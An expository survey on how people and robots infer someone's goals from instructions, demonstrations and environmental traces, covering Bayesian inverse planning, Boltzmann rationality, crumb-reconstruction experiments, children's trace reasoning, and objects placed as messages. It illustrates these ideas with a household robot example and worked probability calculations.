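# Inferring a person's goals from traces in the environment, instructions and demonstrations

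## Three kinds of evidence about what a person wants

Goal inference means using what a person says, what they do and what their actions leave behind to work out what they want. Psychologists study how people do this with one another. Computer scientists try to build it into robots and software assistants, because nobody will write down everything they want from a machine. Most of that engineering work has relied on words and observed behaviour. Since about 2019, a smaller body of work has also drawn on the state in which a person's past actions have left their surroundings.

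Suppose Dana has just bought a household robot. She comes home with some shopping and says, "Put this away, please." The week before, she unpacked a bag while the robot watched, and set the tins on the low shelf with their labels facing out. She has never mentioned the dining table, which is bare wood, twenty years old, and has no water rings, or the shoes by the front door, which stand in pairs with their toes to the wall. The robot has to decide where the tins go and whether it may stand a wet milk carton on the table while it makes room in the fridge.

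Dana's request is an *instruction*, something a person deliberately gives an assistant to say what they want. An instruction can be in words, or it can be a written reward, which is a scoring rule that a programmer might supply, such as one point for every item put away. Dana's unpacking of the bag is a *demonstration*, behaviour a person performs so that an assistant can learn from it. The unmarked table and the paired shoes are *traces*, features of the environment that a person produced or left intact through past actions, without meaning to inform anyone.

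Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, distinguish information that people have "purposefully communicated" from information they have "leaked". A row of shoes at the entrance is one of their examples of leaked information, because somebody had to take the trouble to line them up. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar split between explicit and implicit feedback, and count facial expressions as implicit. Unlike a facial expression, a trace can be observed when the person is absent, so the robot can look at the table while Dana is at work.

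Traces also include signs that something did not happen. *What happened here?*, a paper on how children reason about traces, lists a footprint in the mud and a dirty coffee mug as everyday examples, then raises the question of what people infer from a conspicuous lack of evidence. One example of such a lack is a wooden table with no ring stains after twenty years of dinners.

Something in the environment is a trace of what a person wants only if her own choices helped cause it. *Context* is any fact about the environment that limits what a person can do or mean, whatever caused it. A locked pantry door is context because "put this away" can't mean the pantry. If Dana locked the door to keep the dog out, the lock is also a trace, and the robot has some reason to keep other food away from the dog. If a previous tenant locked it and lost the key, the robot learns nothing about Dana from the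 lock. A robot that treats it as a trace anyway will infer wishes that Dana doesn't have.

In their review *Traces of Our Past*, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) write that an observer must first detect that a person affected the scene, and then reconstruct what they did and why. Order is a useful cue that someone was involved, but not a reliable one, because gravity alone can gather marbles at the bottom of a bowl. The review also discusses objects that people place to communicate, such as a small item left on a seat to claim it. These fall outside the definition of a trace because their owners meant them as messages.

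### States, rewards and Bayes' rule

Models in this field share a few terms. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where each tin is, where the robot is, and whether the carton is on the table. An *action* leads from one state to another, possibly with some chance involved. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and the actions taken in them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) defines a *policy* as the probability of choosing each available action in each state. A *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of acting over time, combines states and actions with a reward for each state and usually a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

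The reward is normally a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of a state:

$$r(s) = \theta_1 f_1(s) + \theta_2 f_2(s) + \dots$$

Let $f_1$ be the number of items put away and $f_2$ the number of rings on the table, and suppose Dana's weights are 1 and −10. A state with six items put away and one ring scores −4. A state with five items put away and no ring scores 5, so she much prefers it. If someone writes a reward for the robot that mentions only the shopping, they effectively set the weight on rings to zero. This reverses the ranking, because the state with the ring now scores 6 and the state without it scores 5.

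Dana's true weights are what the robot doesn't know. It can only hold some hypotheses about them and shift its confidence as evidence comes in, and the rule for doing that is Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

The last term is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before seeing the evidence. The middle term is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the person has that goal. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the possible goals add up to 1, is the *posterior*.

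Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that Dana cares about the table. To use invented numbers, a table might survive twenty years without a ring mark 60% of the time if its owner cares about it, and 5% of the time if not. Multiplying each likelihood by the 50% prior gives 0.30 and 0.025, so the posterior probability that she cares is about 92%. Evidence can strongly favor a hypothesis without being very likely under it, as long as it is much less likely under the alternative.

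Context enters through the same rule. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, condition every term on the environment:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{environment}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

The environment limits which goals are possible and determines which actions would make sense for someone with a given goal, so a robot has to account for it when inferring what a person wants. For example, if the table came from the factory with a varnish that no cup can mark, an unmarked surface is equally likely whether Dana is careful or careless, so the posterior stays at 50%.

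### People who usually choose well

To compute a likelihood, the robot needs a model of how people act on what they want. The obvious candidate, that people always pick the best option, is too brittle. If Dana once left a shoe in the hallway, the hypothesis that she likes tidy shoes would get a likelihood of zero, and no later evidence could revive it. Researchers mostly assume instead that people are *Boltzmann-rational*: they choose better options more often than worse ones, with probability proportional to the exponential of the reward. In the version that Jeon and colleagues use, the probability of choosing option $c$ is

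$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over every option the person could have taken. The number $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. With two options worth 2 and 1, a person with $\beta = 1$ picks the better one 73% of the time, and a person with $\beta = 3$ picks it 95% of the time. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is a coin toss. As $\beta$ grows without limit the person never errs, and each choice becomes a hard constraint that rules out every reward function on which some other option would have scored higher.

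The value of $\beta$ strongly affects what an observer concludes. Suppose the robot thinks Dana is equally likely to value tea at 2 and coffee at 1, or the reverse, and then sees her make tea. With $\beta = 1$, its confidence that she prefers tea rises to 73% after one cup and 88% after a second. With $\beta = 3$, the figures are 95% and 99.8%, so setting $\beta$ too high can make the robot nearly certain after two cups.

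The intuition behind this formula, given in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), is that people act almost at random when little is at stake and almost always choose well when a lot is. Jeon and colleagues derive it as the least committal distribution (the one with maximum entropy) for someone who settles, on average, for an option within a fixed margin of the best. Economists also arrived at this formula, which they call the logit model. In Rawat and Rust's account of it, the person may be choosing perfectly, but based on things the observer can't see, so the choices only look random. This difference matters to how a robot should interpret an odd choice by Dana, which is probably a slip on the first account but may have a good reason behind it on the economists' account.

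### Working backwards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour that an observer assumes to pursue it approximately, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the inverse problem to Stuart Russell in 1998 and to Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* gives the example of a colleague who walks three blocks to a café although the office has a free coffee machine. People act only when the result is worth the time and money it takes, so the colleague must value that café's coffee highly. The input is usually a set of demonstrations, and an algorithm looks for the feature weights that would have made them probable. The method works at scale. Rawat and Rust describe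 a model of travellers' route preferences that researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

*Inverse planning* means inferring a goal by asking which goal would make the observed actions a sensible plan. Baker and colleagues, who named it, proposed it as an account of how people understand each other. They compare it to vision, where the mind works back from an image to the scene that produced it. In their opening example, a woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs the other way. She may move erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be off to her next errand. These explanations assume, respectively, that goals are pursued noisily, that they can change, and that they are made up of subgoals. The observer needs such assumptions to apply Bayes' rule. *AutoToM* (2025) still uses this approach, but automates the building of inverse-planning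 models and infers beliefs as well as goals.

Inverse reinforcement learning and inverse planning overlap so much that Baker and colleagues offer both names for the same idea. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes them by their output. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function, while inverse planning runs a model of a planner in reverse to find the intent behind the behaviour, typically by scoring a short list of candidate goals.

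Both face the difficulty that many rewards fit the same behaviour. The Boltzmann formula already shows a mild form of it, since options worth 102 and 101 produce exactly the same 73% as options worth 2 and 1. Rawat and Rust set out a more troublesome form. Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward $r$ by

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s)$$

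where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $p$ gives the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. Whatever the new reward adds on entering a state it takes away again on leaving, so the ranking of policies doesn't change, and no amount of watching in that environment can separate $r_h$ from $r$. In an environment where actions have other effects, the terms no longer cancel and the two rewards can recommend different things. Dana's tins are a domestic version of the trouble. She may like them low, or she may just dislike fetching the stepladder. The robot would do well in her present kitchen on either theory, and might get it wrong in a kitchen where every shelf is within reach.

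What we infer about a person's goals also depends on how we model the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier methods assume people follow a fixed policy. If someone who has just moved in opens three cupboards while looking for the cups, a method with that assumption could wrongly infer that they want the cupboards open.

### What instructions leave out

With all this machinery available, it is fair to ask why Dana shouldn't simply say what she wants. The trouble is that a chore is a request for a difference. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, observe that people ask for the ways in which they want the house to change, and forget the things that should stay the same, because there are so many of them and because people are used to having them. Their example is a robot waiter that earns one point for every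 dish it serves. It has a reason to hurry and no reason to stay clean, so it may track oil across the furniture or knock over a cabinet of wine. (It may also split each dish into several smaller ones to collect more points, but that is a flaw in how the designer scored the task, not something left unsaid about the room.)

The omission has a precedent in the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They wanted to express the effects of actions in formal logic and found that they also had to express the non-effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with an object that someone paints blue and then moves to the garden. Rules stating only that painting sets the colour and moving sets the position don't imply that the object is still blue. Someone has to add a rule that moving leaves colour unchanged, and $M$ actions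 and $N$ properties require nearly $M \times N$ such rules. Logicians have more or less solved this version by assuming that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does.

Shah and colleagues extend the idea to rewards, which tend to specify the task and leave out the *frame conditions*, the things that should stay as they are while the robot does it. The logicians' default lets a robot predict what will stay the same, but not work out what should. A robot can predict that its route will break a vase and still follow that route, because nobody gave broken vases a negative weight in the reward.

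Better language understanding has not closed the gap. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, count preservation requirements among the constraints that users of current software agents may leave out, and *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) concerns requirements that users expect an agent to meet but never state. Demonstrations can fill part of the gap. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) considers a robot told to "Prepare an apple", an instruction that several different actions would satisfy. The robot looks for the preference that is most probable given the instruction, a few earlier demonstrations and the current environment. But a demonstration covers only what the person thought to show. Dana's demonstration covered tins, and it did not occur to her to show that milk should not go on the table.

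However, Dana has often worked for years at what she left out, which is why traces are useful. Shah and Krasheninnikov's rule of thumb is that a state of affairs is informative when it took effort. Few preferences would lead a person to line up shoes every evening, so lined-up shoes are strong evidence for those few. Dust gathers on top of the bookcase under almost any preference, so it is nearly as likely under one as under another, and a robot that finds it learns almost nothing about whether Dana would like it gone.

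## Cookie crumbs in a room: how people infer a goal from a trace

To apply Bayes' rule to a trace, an observer needs to estimate how likely the trace is under each goal. This requires reasoning about actions the observer didn't see, because a goal affects the room only through what the person does. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) proposes that people do this by reconstructing what happened, and compares a model of that process with people's judgments.

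The setting is a deliberately simple room, a seven-by-seven grid with goals A, B and C in three corners, one to three doors, and sometimes a few walls. Somebody came in through a door and walked to a goal, and the only trace they left is a pile of cookie crumbs on one square. The observer has to work out which door they used and which goal they wanted.

### Adding up the routes

The model gives each combination of a door $d$ and a goal $g$ a likelihood:

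$$\ell(s \mid d, g) = \sum_{t} p(s \mid t)\; p(t \mid d, g)$$

Here $s$ is the scene, including the crumbs, and the sum is over every trajectory $t$, meaning every route through the room.

The factor $p(t \mid d, g)$ is the probability that someone who entered by door $d$ and wanted goal $g$ would take route $t$. Lopez-Brau and colleagues compute it with a Boltzmann-rational planner that gets a penalty of 1 for every step. They set the rationality parameter $\beta$ to about 6.7, which is high enough that the planner almost never takes a detour, and equally short routes are equally likely.

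The factor $p(s \mid t)$ is the probability that a person on route $t$ would leave this pile. The model assumes that the visitor drops one pile and is equally likely to drop it on any square of the route. If the route crosses the crumbs, the factor is therefore $1/|t|$, where $|t|$ is the length of the route. Otherwise it is 0.

Suppose a room has one door. Goal A has a single efficient route of 4 squares, which crosses the crumbs. Goal B has two equally good routes of 6 squares, and only one of them crosses the crumbs. The likelihoods are

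$$\ell(s \mid A) = 1 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{4}, \qquad \ell(s \mid B) = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 = \tfrac{1}{12}$$

If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability of A is now 75%. B is less likely partly because a visitor heading there could have gone the other way, and partly because a longer route has more places to drop the crumbs. Without the alternative route, the probability of A would be only 60%.

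The same calculation also infers which door the person entered through, since a reconstructed route has a start as well as an end. In one room, the crumbs suggest the person entered through door 1 and rule out goal B, but the goal could still be A or C. In another, the crumbs make the goal clear but not the door.

### Judging, drawing and counting

In the first experiment, 40 people looked at 23 such rooms and used sliders to rate every goal, and every door if there were several. The researchers had fixed the model's parameters before collecting any data. They had also designed the rooms so that neither picking the goal nearest the crumbs nor drawing a straight line from the door through the crumbs would reliably find the right goal. The model's probabilities correlated with the average ratings at r = 0.94, and people were unsure in the same rooms where the model's predictions were uncertain.

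To test whether people were reacting to the layout without reconstructing what had happened, the researchers trained a regression to predict the goal ratings from the number of doors and the distances between crumbs, goals and doors. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at only r = 0.49. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the regression, because the researchers trained it on which goal people had rated highest in each room but not on how confident they were.

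In the second experiment, 40 people drew the route they thought the visitor had taken. Each route had to start at a door, cross the crumbs and end at a goal. On average, the drawn routes were almost 17,000 times more probable under the model than under a baseline that picks each step at random without doubling back. This comparison is a weak test, because nearly any sensible route would be more probable under the model than under that baseline.

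In a better test, the researchers counted how many drawings started at each door and finished at each goal, and these counts predicted the ratings from the first experiment (r = 0.89). Each person drew only one route per room, so the counts would not have matched the ratings if everyone had drawn the most probable route. Lopez-Brau and colleagues conclude that people sample a possible past, choosing more probable ones more often. Averages over 40 people can't quite establish this, though, because people who were each certain of their answer, but disagreed with one another, could produce the same mix of drawings.

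In the third experiment, another 40 participants judged whether one person or two had been in each of 15 rooms containing two piles of crumbs. The model compares the sum over single routes that cross both piles with a sum over pairs of routes that account for one pile each. Its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.76, compared with 0.19 for a regression on surface features. The fit was worst in rooms where one answer was only moderately more likely, as expected if people find it hard to compare the two sums precisely. With only 15 rooms, the 95% confidence interval for the model's correlation is wide, from 0.43 to 0.91.

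### How much rests on the assumptions

Before they started, participants in the first experiment read that visitors were equally likely to use any door and walked directly to one goal. The results therefore show that people can reason well under these assumptions once they have read them, but not that people make the same assumptions about a real kitchen.

In *Leave a trace*, Teo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that people move efficiently by giving some of them a reason not to. In their apartment, one of two flatmates takes a snack from the fridge and drops crumbs somewhere on the way back. Fifty people planned an ordinary trip to the fridge, and fifty others planned to steal a third flatmate's snack without getting caught. The group planning a theft took longer routes back, often wandering around the kitchen so that the crumbs might land somewhere less incriminating. Their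 routes to the fridge, when they had no crumbs to drop, were about as long as the other group's.

Another 100 people played detective. Those who knew they were dealing with a thief gave less certain answers, which makes sense if a clever thief leaves less revealing crumbs. In the researchers' full model, the detective simulates a thief who simulates a naive detective. This model correlated with people's judgments at 0.97 for ordinary snackers and 0.93 for thieves. However, a model in which suspects are equally likely to take any route, regardless of length, reached 0.94 for both, and a regression on four straight-line distances reached 0.95 for both.

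So in these scenes, assuming efficient movement does very little to help predict what detectives conclude. This qualifies Jara-Ettinger and Schachner's claim that simple heuristics can't explain such inferences. It doesn't overturn the crumb experiments, because here crumbs near a flatmate's room tend to incriminate that flatmate under all three models, whereas Lopez-Brau and colleagues designed their rooms so that closeness alone wouldn't give the right answer. Teo and colleagues suggest changing the layouts and furniture so that the explanations make different predictions.

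Another strong assumption is that the planner has a complete map of the room, since a real visitor may have to search for something. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hungry student who can't see which food truck has parked behind a wall. A single picture shows the student walking back around the wall towards a Korean truck, with a Lebanese truck on the far side. The paper's model infers that the student went to look for Mexican food, found none, and is settling for Korean. That is the natural reading, but the researchers did not collect human judgments for this case.

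The assumption of a single goal also matters. If someone fetches a book from corner A before leaving their plate in corner C, the crumbs may lie on a square that no efficient route from the door would cross. Under the model, those crumbs could only come from a very improbable detour, and the goal with the highest probability may be one the visitor never had.

The rule for dropping crumbs also affects the answer. Suppose a visitor has an independent 5% chance of dropping a pile on each square, instead of dropping exactly one pile per visit. A longer route then lowers a hypothesis's probability much less, and the probability of goal A in the worked example falls from 75% to 69%. In messier settings, the chance of leaving a trace depends on what the person was doing and what objects they were using. Lopez-Brau and colleagues propose replacing their rule with a physics simulator, which would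 leave the rest of the model unchanged.

### What children make of a trace

*What happened here?* reports that children reconstruct actions from indirect evidence and, when there is none, consider how hard it would have been to conceal. Someone who lifts an upside-down cup full of rice and puts it back will probably leave a few grains on the table, but someone who lifts a cup holding a few large rocks can do so without leaving any sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lifting the rice cup leaves a clean table 10% of the time, lifting the rock cup leaves one 90% of the time, and the initial probability that someone lifted the cup is 50%. A clean table lowers that probability to 9% for the rice, but only to 47% for the rocks.

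Young children also don't seem to assume that everyone knows where things are. *The Signature of All Things* (2020) reports that 35 children aged four to six could match a person's state of mind to the trace that person had left, which was a set of open drawers in a dresser. According to Jara-Ettinger and Schachner's account of this work, children use the pattern of open and closed drawers to judge whether someone was searching or just playing, and whether a searcher knew where to look.

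Children also consider efficiency when judging whether a design was copied. *Children use inverse planning to detect social transmission in design of artifacts* (2020) describes an experiment in which 52 children aged seven to nine saw pairs of identical designs. They were less likely to infer copying when the design was efficient. This is good Bayesian reasoning, because two people who want a short track will often build the same one independently but are unlikely to add the same pointless bend.

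Some of these abilities develop during the preschool years. In *What happened?*, Civelek, Völter and Seed (2021) covered two cups with foil. Behind a barrier, they punctured one cover while hiding a reward and the other with a stick. Preschoolers could find the reward by connecting each hole to the object that had made it, and so could capuchin monkeys after some extra experience. Reversing the order of the two events disrupted the three-year-olds and the monkeys, but four-year-olds still did better than chance.

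Vervet monkeys use different alarm calls for different predators, but they fail to infer from a python's tracks that it is hiding in a nearby bush, even after they have seen pythons make such tracks. Lopez-Brau and colleagues suggest that to make such inferences, an animal may need not only to understand others and objects but also to combine the two kinds of understanding. When they wrote, it was an open question whether the children in these studies reconstruct events the way the crumb model does.

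### Shortcuts and sampling

People may not always reconstruct events. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner point out that we call someone disorganized on seeing a messy room, apparently without working out who dropped each sock and when. They also think that people can store the result of an earlier inference as a simple association, so they don't have to repeat the reasoning. These associations help people interpret objects that others place as messages. Some reconstruction happens in perception. People who see a whole cookie replaced by a bitten one can have the illusion that the bite appeared gradually.

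*From chopped to cooked* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people use both simulation and shortcuts to infer what a kitchen is for. Participants saw small kitchens and judged whether each was for making tomato salad or onion salad. The paper's model calculates how many steps a cook would need for each dish, without reconstructing how anybody arranged the counters. It then gives the quicker dish a higher probability, using the Boltzmann formula with the number of steps as a negative reward. A separate group estimated how long each salad would take, and the difference between their estimates predicted the first group's judgments at r = 0.97. When the question was whether a kitchen was for one cook or two, the time difference predicted judgments less well, at 0.59, but adding the number of cutting boards raised the fit to 0.97. This analysis was exploratory, but it makes sense that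 people would count the boards before simulating two cooks getting in each other's way.

Full reconstruction also takes a lot of computation. The crumb model picks a door and a goal, simulates a walk, and discards it if it misses the crumbs. Chandra and colleagues report that this took over 300,000 simulated walks per goal in a room with fewer than 49 free squares. It seems unlikely that anyone does this when they glance at the floor.

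Chandra and colleagues found a way to waste fewer walks. In their version, the observer sees the person partway through a journey instead of seeing crumbs. The mathematics hardly changes, since a snapshot that is equally likely to catch the person anywhere on a path also has a probability of one over the path's length. (Shah and colleagues use a similar sum over pasts for household robots.) For each possible goal, the algorithm does the following:

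1. Simulate a walk forward from the observed square to the goal.
2. Extend the path backward from the same square, preferring earlier squares from which someone with that goal would probably have moved here.
3. Toss a weighted coin at each backward step to decide whether to stop.
4. Weight the finished path to correct for the choices in steps 2 and 3, so that the estimated likelihood is right on average.

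Tracing paths backward from the observed square ensures that every path passes through it. The idea comes from computer graphics, where programs trace light backward from the camera because most rays from a lamp never reach the camera. Working backward also removes the need for a short list of starting points, such as the doors of a room. This helps in cases like that of a driver on the way to work, who might have started from any house in the city.

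The researchers report comparable results with 10 samples per goal, 30,000 times fewer than the earlier team used. That ratio probably overstates the new method's advantage on easy problems, because the number the earlier team used may have been more than they needed. In the original kind of room with two doors, the average error with 10 samples was 0.026 for the new method and 0.063 for the old one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

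The new method's advantage is much clearer on a harder task, in which a fire alarm interrupts someone who is spelling a word with six letter blocks. The observer has to infer the word and which blocks the person has touched. The old method's error with 10 samples was 0.985, too high to be useful. The new method's was 0.358, which is much lower but still substantial. The model's inferences also correlated strongly with those of human participants, 200 for each type of task.

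Each simulated path continues to the goal, so the algorithm also predicts what the person will do next. In one puzzle, a person stands beside a green key, and both human observers and the model infer that the person will pick it up to reach a blue gem behind a locked door.

Needing few samples makes an algorithm a more plausible account of human thought, but it isn't evidence that people use it. Chandra and colleagues hoped to look for such evidence in eye movements. *Multimodal inference through mental simulation* (Beller, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has since reported a similar study of a physical problem, in which people infer which hole a ball fell through into a box of obstacles. A model that runs simulations only from the more promising holes accurately predicted both people's judgments and where they looked. This supports the idea that people simulate physical events selectively, but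 it doesn't show how they simulate other people, who, unlike a ball, have goals.

### Sounds, heat and witnesses

Beller and colleagues' participants could use sounds as well as sights, and the crumb model extends easily to sounds. The scene $s$ includes whatever the observer heard, and a route counts only if it would have produced both the crumbs and the noises. Wu, Brockbank and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Whodunnit?* with 90 people and 20 household scenarios, most of them about which of two people had taken a snack from the fridge. Participants saw the final scene, heard a recording of footsteps and doors, or got both.

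On a scale where 50 means undecided and 100 means certain and correct, people averaged about 61 with one kind of evidence and 69 with both. One scenario had no crumbs, but the recording had sixteen steps each way, which pointed to the person who lived further from the fridge. A simulation model predicted people's accuracy across all the scenarios at r = 0.87. It did better on visual evidence (0.96) than on sound (0.79), perhaps because people, unlike the model, lose count of footsteps.

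In another scenario, people who saw the crumbs and heard the recording did worse than people who only heard the recording. The crumbs lay closer to one person, while the recording had ten steps to the fridge and 22 back, so either person could have taken a roundabout route back. Wu and colleagues suspect that participants relied too much on what they saw, which takes less effort than counting steps, but they also consider whether the crumbs brought more explanations to mind and left people less sure.

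Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) turned this sort of puzzle into an AI benchmark called *MARPLE*, with longer stories and evidence in words as well as images and sounds. A typical question is which of two people turned on the laundry, and a method scores well if it gets the answer early in the story. In the original tests, people beat every AI system, including GPT-4, which newer language models have since overtaken.

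Machines can also use traces that people can't see. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs recent human actions from ordinary, thermal and ultraviolet images, with a dataset of 100 recorded scenes. Combining the sensors worked significantly better than using any one alone. The reconstruction gives an observer a better idea of the person's trajectory, but inferring the goal still requires a model of how people pursue goals.

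Testimony is harder to combine with traces because witnesses can be wrong. In the worked example, the crumbs gave goal A a probability of 75%. Suppose a witness says that the visitor went to B, and that such witnesses are right 80% of the time, regardless of the crumbs. The probability of A then drops to 43%. If they are right only 60% of the time, A is still more likely, at 67%. The conclusion therefore depends on how reliable the witness is, which an investigator will rarely know. *VeriScene* (2026), a system that reconstructs alleged crimes, uses photographs of the scene and two or three witness statements, at least one of them partly unreliable. When its reconstruction rests on a contradiction that it can't resolve, it lists the conflicting items for a human to examine instead of silently choosing one account.

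## A chair in a doorway and a teaching demonstration: evidence meant to be read

People sometimes arrange objects, or move in a particular way, because they expect somebody to notice and draw a conclusion, unlike the visitor who dropped the cookie crumbs. The observer should then infer something different than from an accidental trace, even if the scene looks exactly the same. We can move a chair that a cleaner forgot in a doorway and walk through, but if somebody left it there for us to find, we should probably use another door.

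A hat on a seat, an ironing board in a parking space and a rope a few inches above a lawn are all messages of this kind, and none of them would stop a determined person. In a conference abstract, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger outlined an explanation of how people understand such messages. The full account appeared in 2023, in their article *People can use the placement of objects to infer communicative goals* and in Lopez-Brau's dissertation, *The Social Representation of the Physical World*. Pragmatics is the study of how listeners get more out of a sentence than its literal meaning. This work is about a kind of physical pragmatics, in which people interpret the placement of objects in much the same way.

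### An obstacle too weak to stop anyone

The model involves two people who never meet. One of them can put boulders in front of door A or door B, and then leaves. The other arrives later and chooses a door. The visitor gives each door $a$ a score:

$$U(a) = R(a) - C(a) + \phi \, P(\text{the other person wants } a \mid \text{what they moved})$$

Here $R(a)$ is how much the visitor likes the door, $C(a)$ is the effort of getting past whatever is in front of it, and $\phi$ is how much the visitor cares about the other person's wishes. The visitor estimates those wishes by inverse planning. Moving a boulder in front of door B takes work and makes that door less attractive, so whoever did it probably wants people to use door A.

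Suppose the visitor prefers door B by 2.5 points, and each boulder in front of it takes 1 point of effort to pass. If $\phi = 0$, it takes three boulders to make A the better choice. If $\phi = 10$ and one boulder makes the visitor 90% sure that the other person wants them to use A, then door A scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 and door B scores 2.5 − 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.5, so one boulder is enough. In the researchers' simulations, someone who expects visitors to think only about effort adds more boulders as the visitors' preference for B grows, while someone who expects them to wonder why the boulder is there places just one.

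Someone who puts up a weak obstacle, such as a single boulder, probably expects visitors to take the hint. The work would be wasted if visitors ignored other people's wishes. Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger tested this inference with 80 people in the US, who saw maps on which a farmer had put one, two or three boulders in front of some pomegranates to protect them from hikers.

Half of the participants learned that hikers thought the boulders were part of the landscape. These participants concluded from a single boulder that the farmer didn't expect hikers to want pomegranates very much. The other half learned that hikers knew a farmer had put the boulders there. They concluded from a single boulder that the farmer expected hikers to be cooperative, and possibly to want the pomegranates quite a lot. As the number of boulders rose, this group thought the farmer expected hikers to want the fruit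 more and cooperate less.

The model's predictions correlated with the judgments at r = 0.97, and at 0.98 in a replication. The correlation fell to 0.29 when the model left out the hikers' effort, but only to 0.91 when it left out the farmer's. People therefore seem to think mainly about how much an obstacle gets in the way, and less about how much work it took to put there. The caveat from the crumb experiments also applies here, because participants had read beforehand how everyone in the story thinks.

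To test whether people just learn what such objects mean, as they do with traffic cones, the researchers used objects with no established meaning, including a plant, a hat, a pile of books and a fishbowl. Eighty people saw two doors, one with an object in the middle of the doorway and the other with the same object beside it. When asked at which door someone was trying to tell them something, 72.5% chose the one with the object in the way.

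In the next experiment, 160 people saw one door with an object and one without, and judged whether someone wanted them to use or avoid the door with the object. When the object stood in the doorway, 87.5% said to avoid it. When it stood to one side, 60% did, which was not significantly different from chance. The researchers also asked 133 adults of the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, about the doors of a friend's house. With an object in the doorway, 86% thought the owner wanted them to stay away, compared with 30% when the object was beside the door.

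When an object has a conventional meaning, that convention matters more than whether the object is in the way. With traffic cones, construction tape and stanchions, everyone avoided the door if the object was in the way, and 93% did if it wasn't. New conventions also seem to form quickly. In the last experiment, 160 people interpreted an object in a doorway and were told they were right, whatever they had answered. They then saw another door with only a picture on it. If the picture showed the same object, 67.5% concluded that they should avoid the door, compared with 44% if it showed a different one.

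These experiments don't test a difficult part of the problem, recognizing whether an object is a message, because the questions presuppose that somebody meant something. The model relies on a similar assumption. Lopez-Brau points out that people might not take a wallet or a soccer ball in the same doorway for a message, because the wallet looks dropped and the ball might have rolled there. The model can't make this distinction, since it represents only how much an object helps or hinders people. A household robot that used the model unchanged could mistake a delivery bag on the doorstep for a request to stay out.

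Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, report that people expect a communicative body movement to make it obvious that it has no other purpose. A wave of the hand, for example, doesn't move anything. The lack of another purpose is a less helpful cue for demonstrations, because the demonstrator usually also wants to get the job done.

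### Showing someone how, or just doing it

Someone cooking chicken washes their hands after touching the raw meat. Someone teaching a beginner to cook it does the same, but makes sure the beginner sees. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) presents a model of this difference called pedagogical inverse reinforcement learning.

The model starts with a person who is just doing a task. This person is Boltzmann-rational, which gives a probability $P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R)$ that they take trajectory $j$ if their reward function is $R$. An observer who assumes that this is what they are watching applies Bayes' rule:

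$$P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j) \propto P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R)\, P(R)$$

A teacher anticipates this inference, and chooses a trajectory for what it will make the observer believe:

$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

$\alpha$ measures how carefully the teacher chooses. At $\alpha = 0$, the choice is random, and as $\alpha$ grows, the teacher more reliably picks the trajectory that best reveals the reward. The idea comes from models of teaching by example. For teaching someone what an even number is, the numbers 2, 18 and 202 are much better examples than 2, 2 and 2, although all of them are even.

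An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the evidence from a detour. Dana's robot doesn't know whether it may drive on the rug and considers both possibilities equally likely. Dana can cross the room straight over the bare floor or detour across the rug. When she is just crossing the room, she takes the detour 10% of the time if the rug is allowed and 2% of the time if it isn't. The formulas then give the following results.

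| What Dana is doing | Chance of a detour if the rug is allowed | Chance of a detour if it isn't | Probability that the rug is allowed, given a detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just crossing the room | 10% | 2% | 83% |
| Showing, with $\alpha = 1$ | 64% | 24% | 72% |
| Showing, with $\alpha = 3$ | 84% | 3% | 96% |

A detour from a careful teacher is stronger evidence than the same detour from someone just crossing the room. But a teacher with $\alpha = 1$ is so unselective that she often walks over a forbidden rug, and the robot learns less from her than from someone who isn't teaching.

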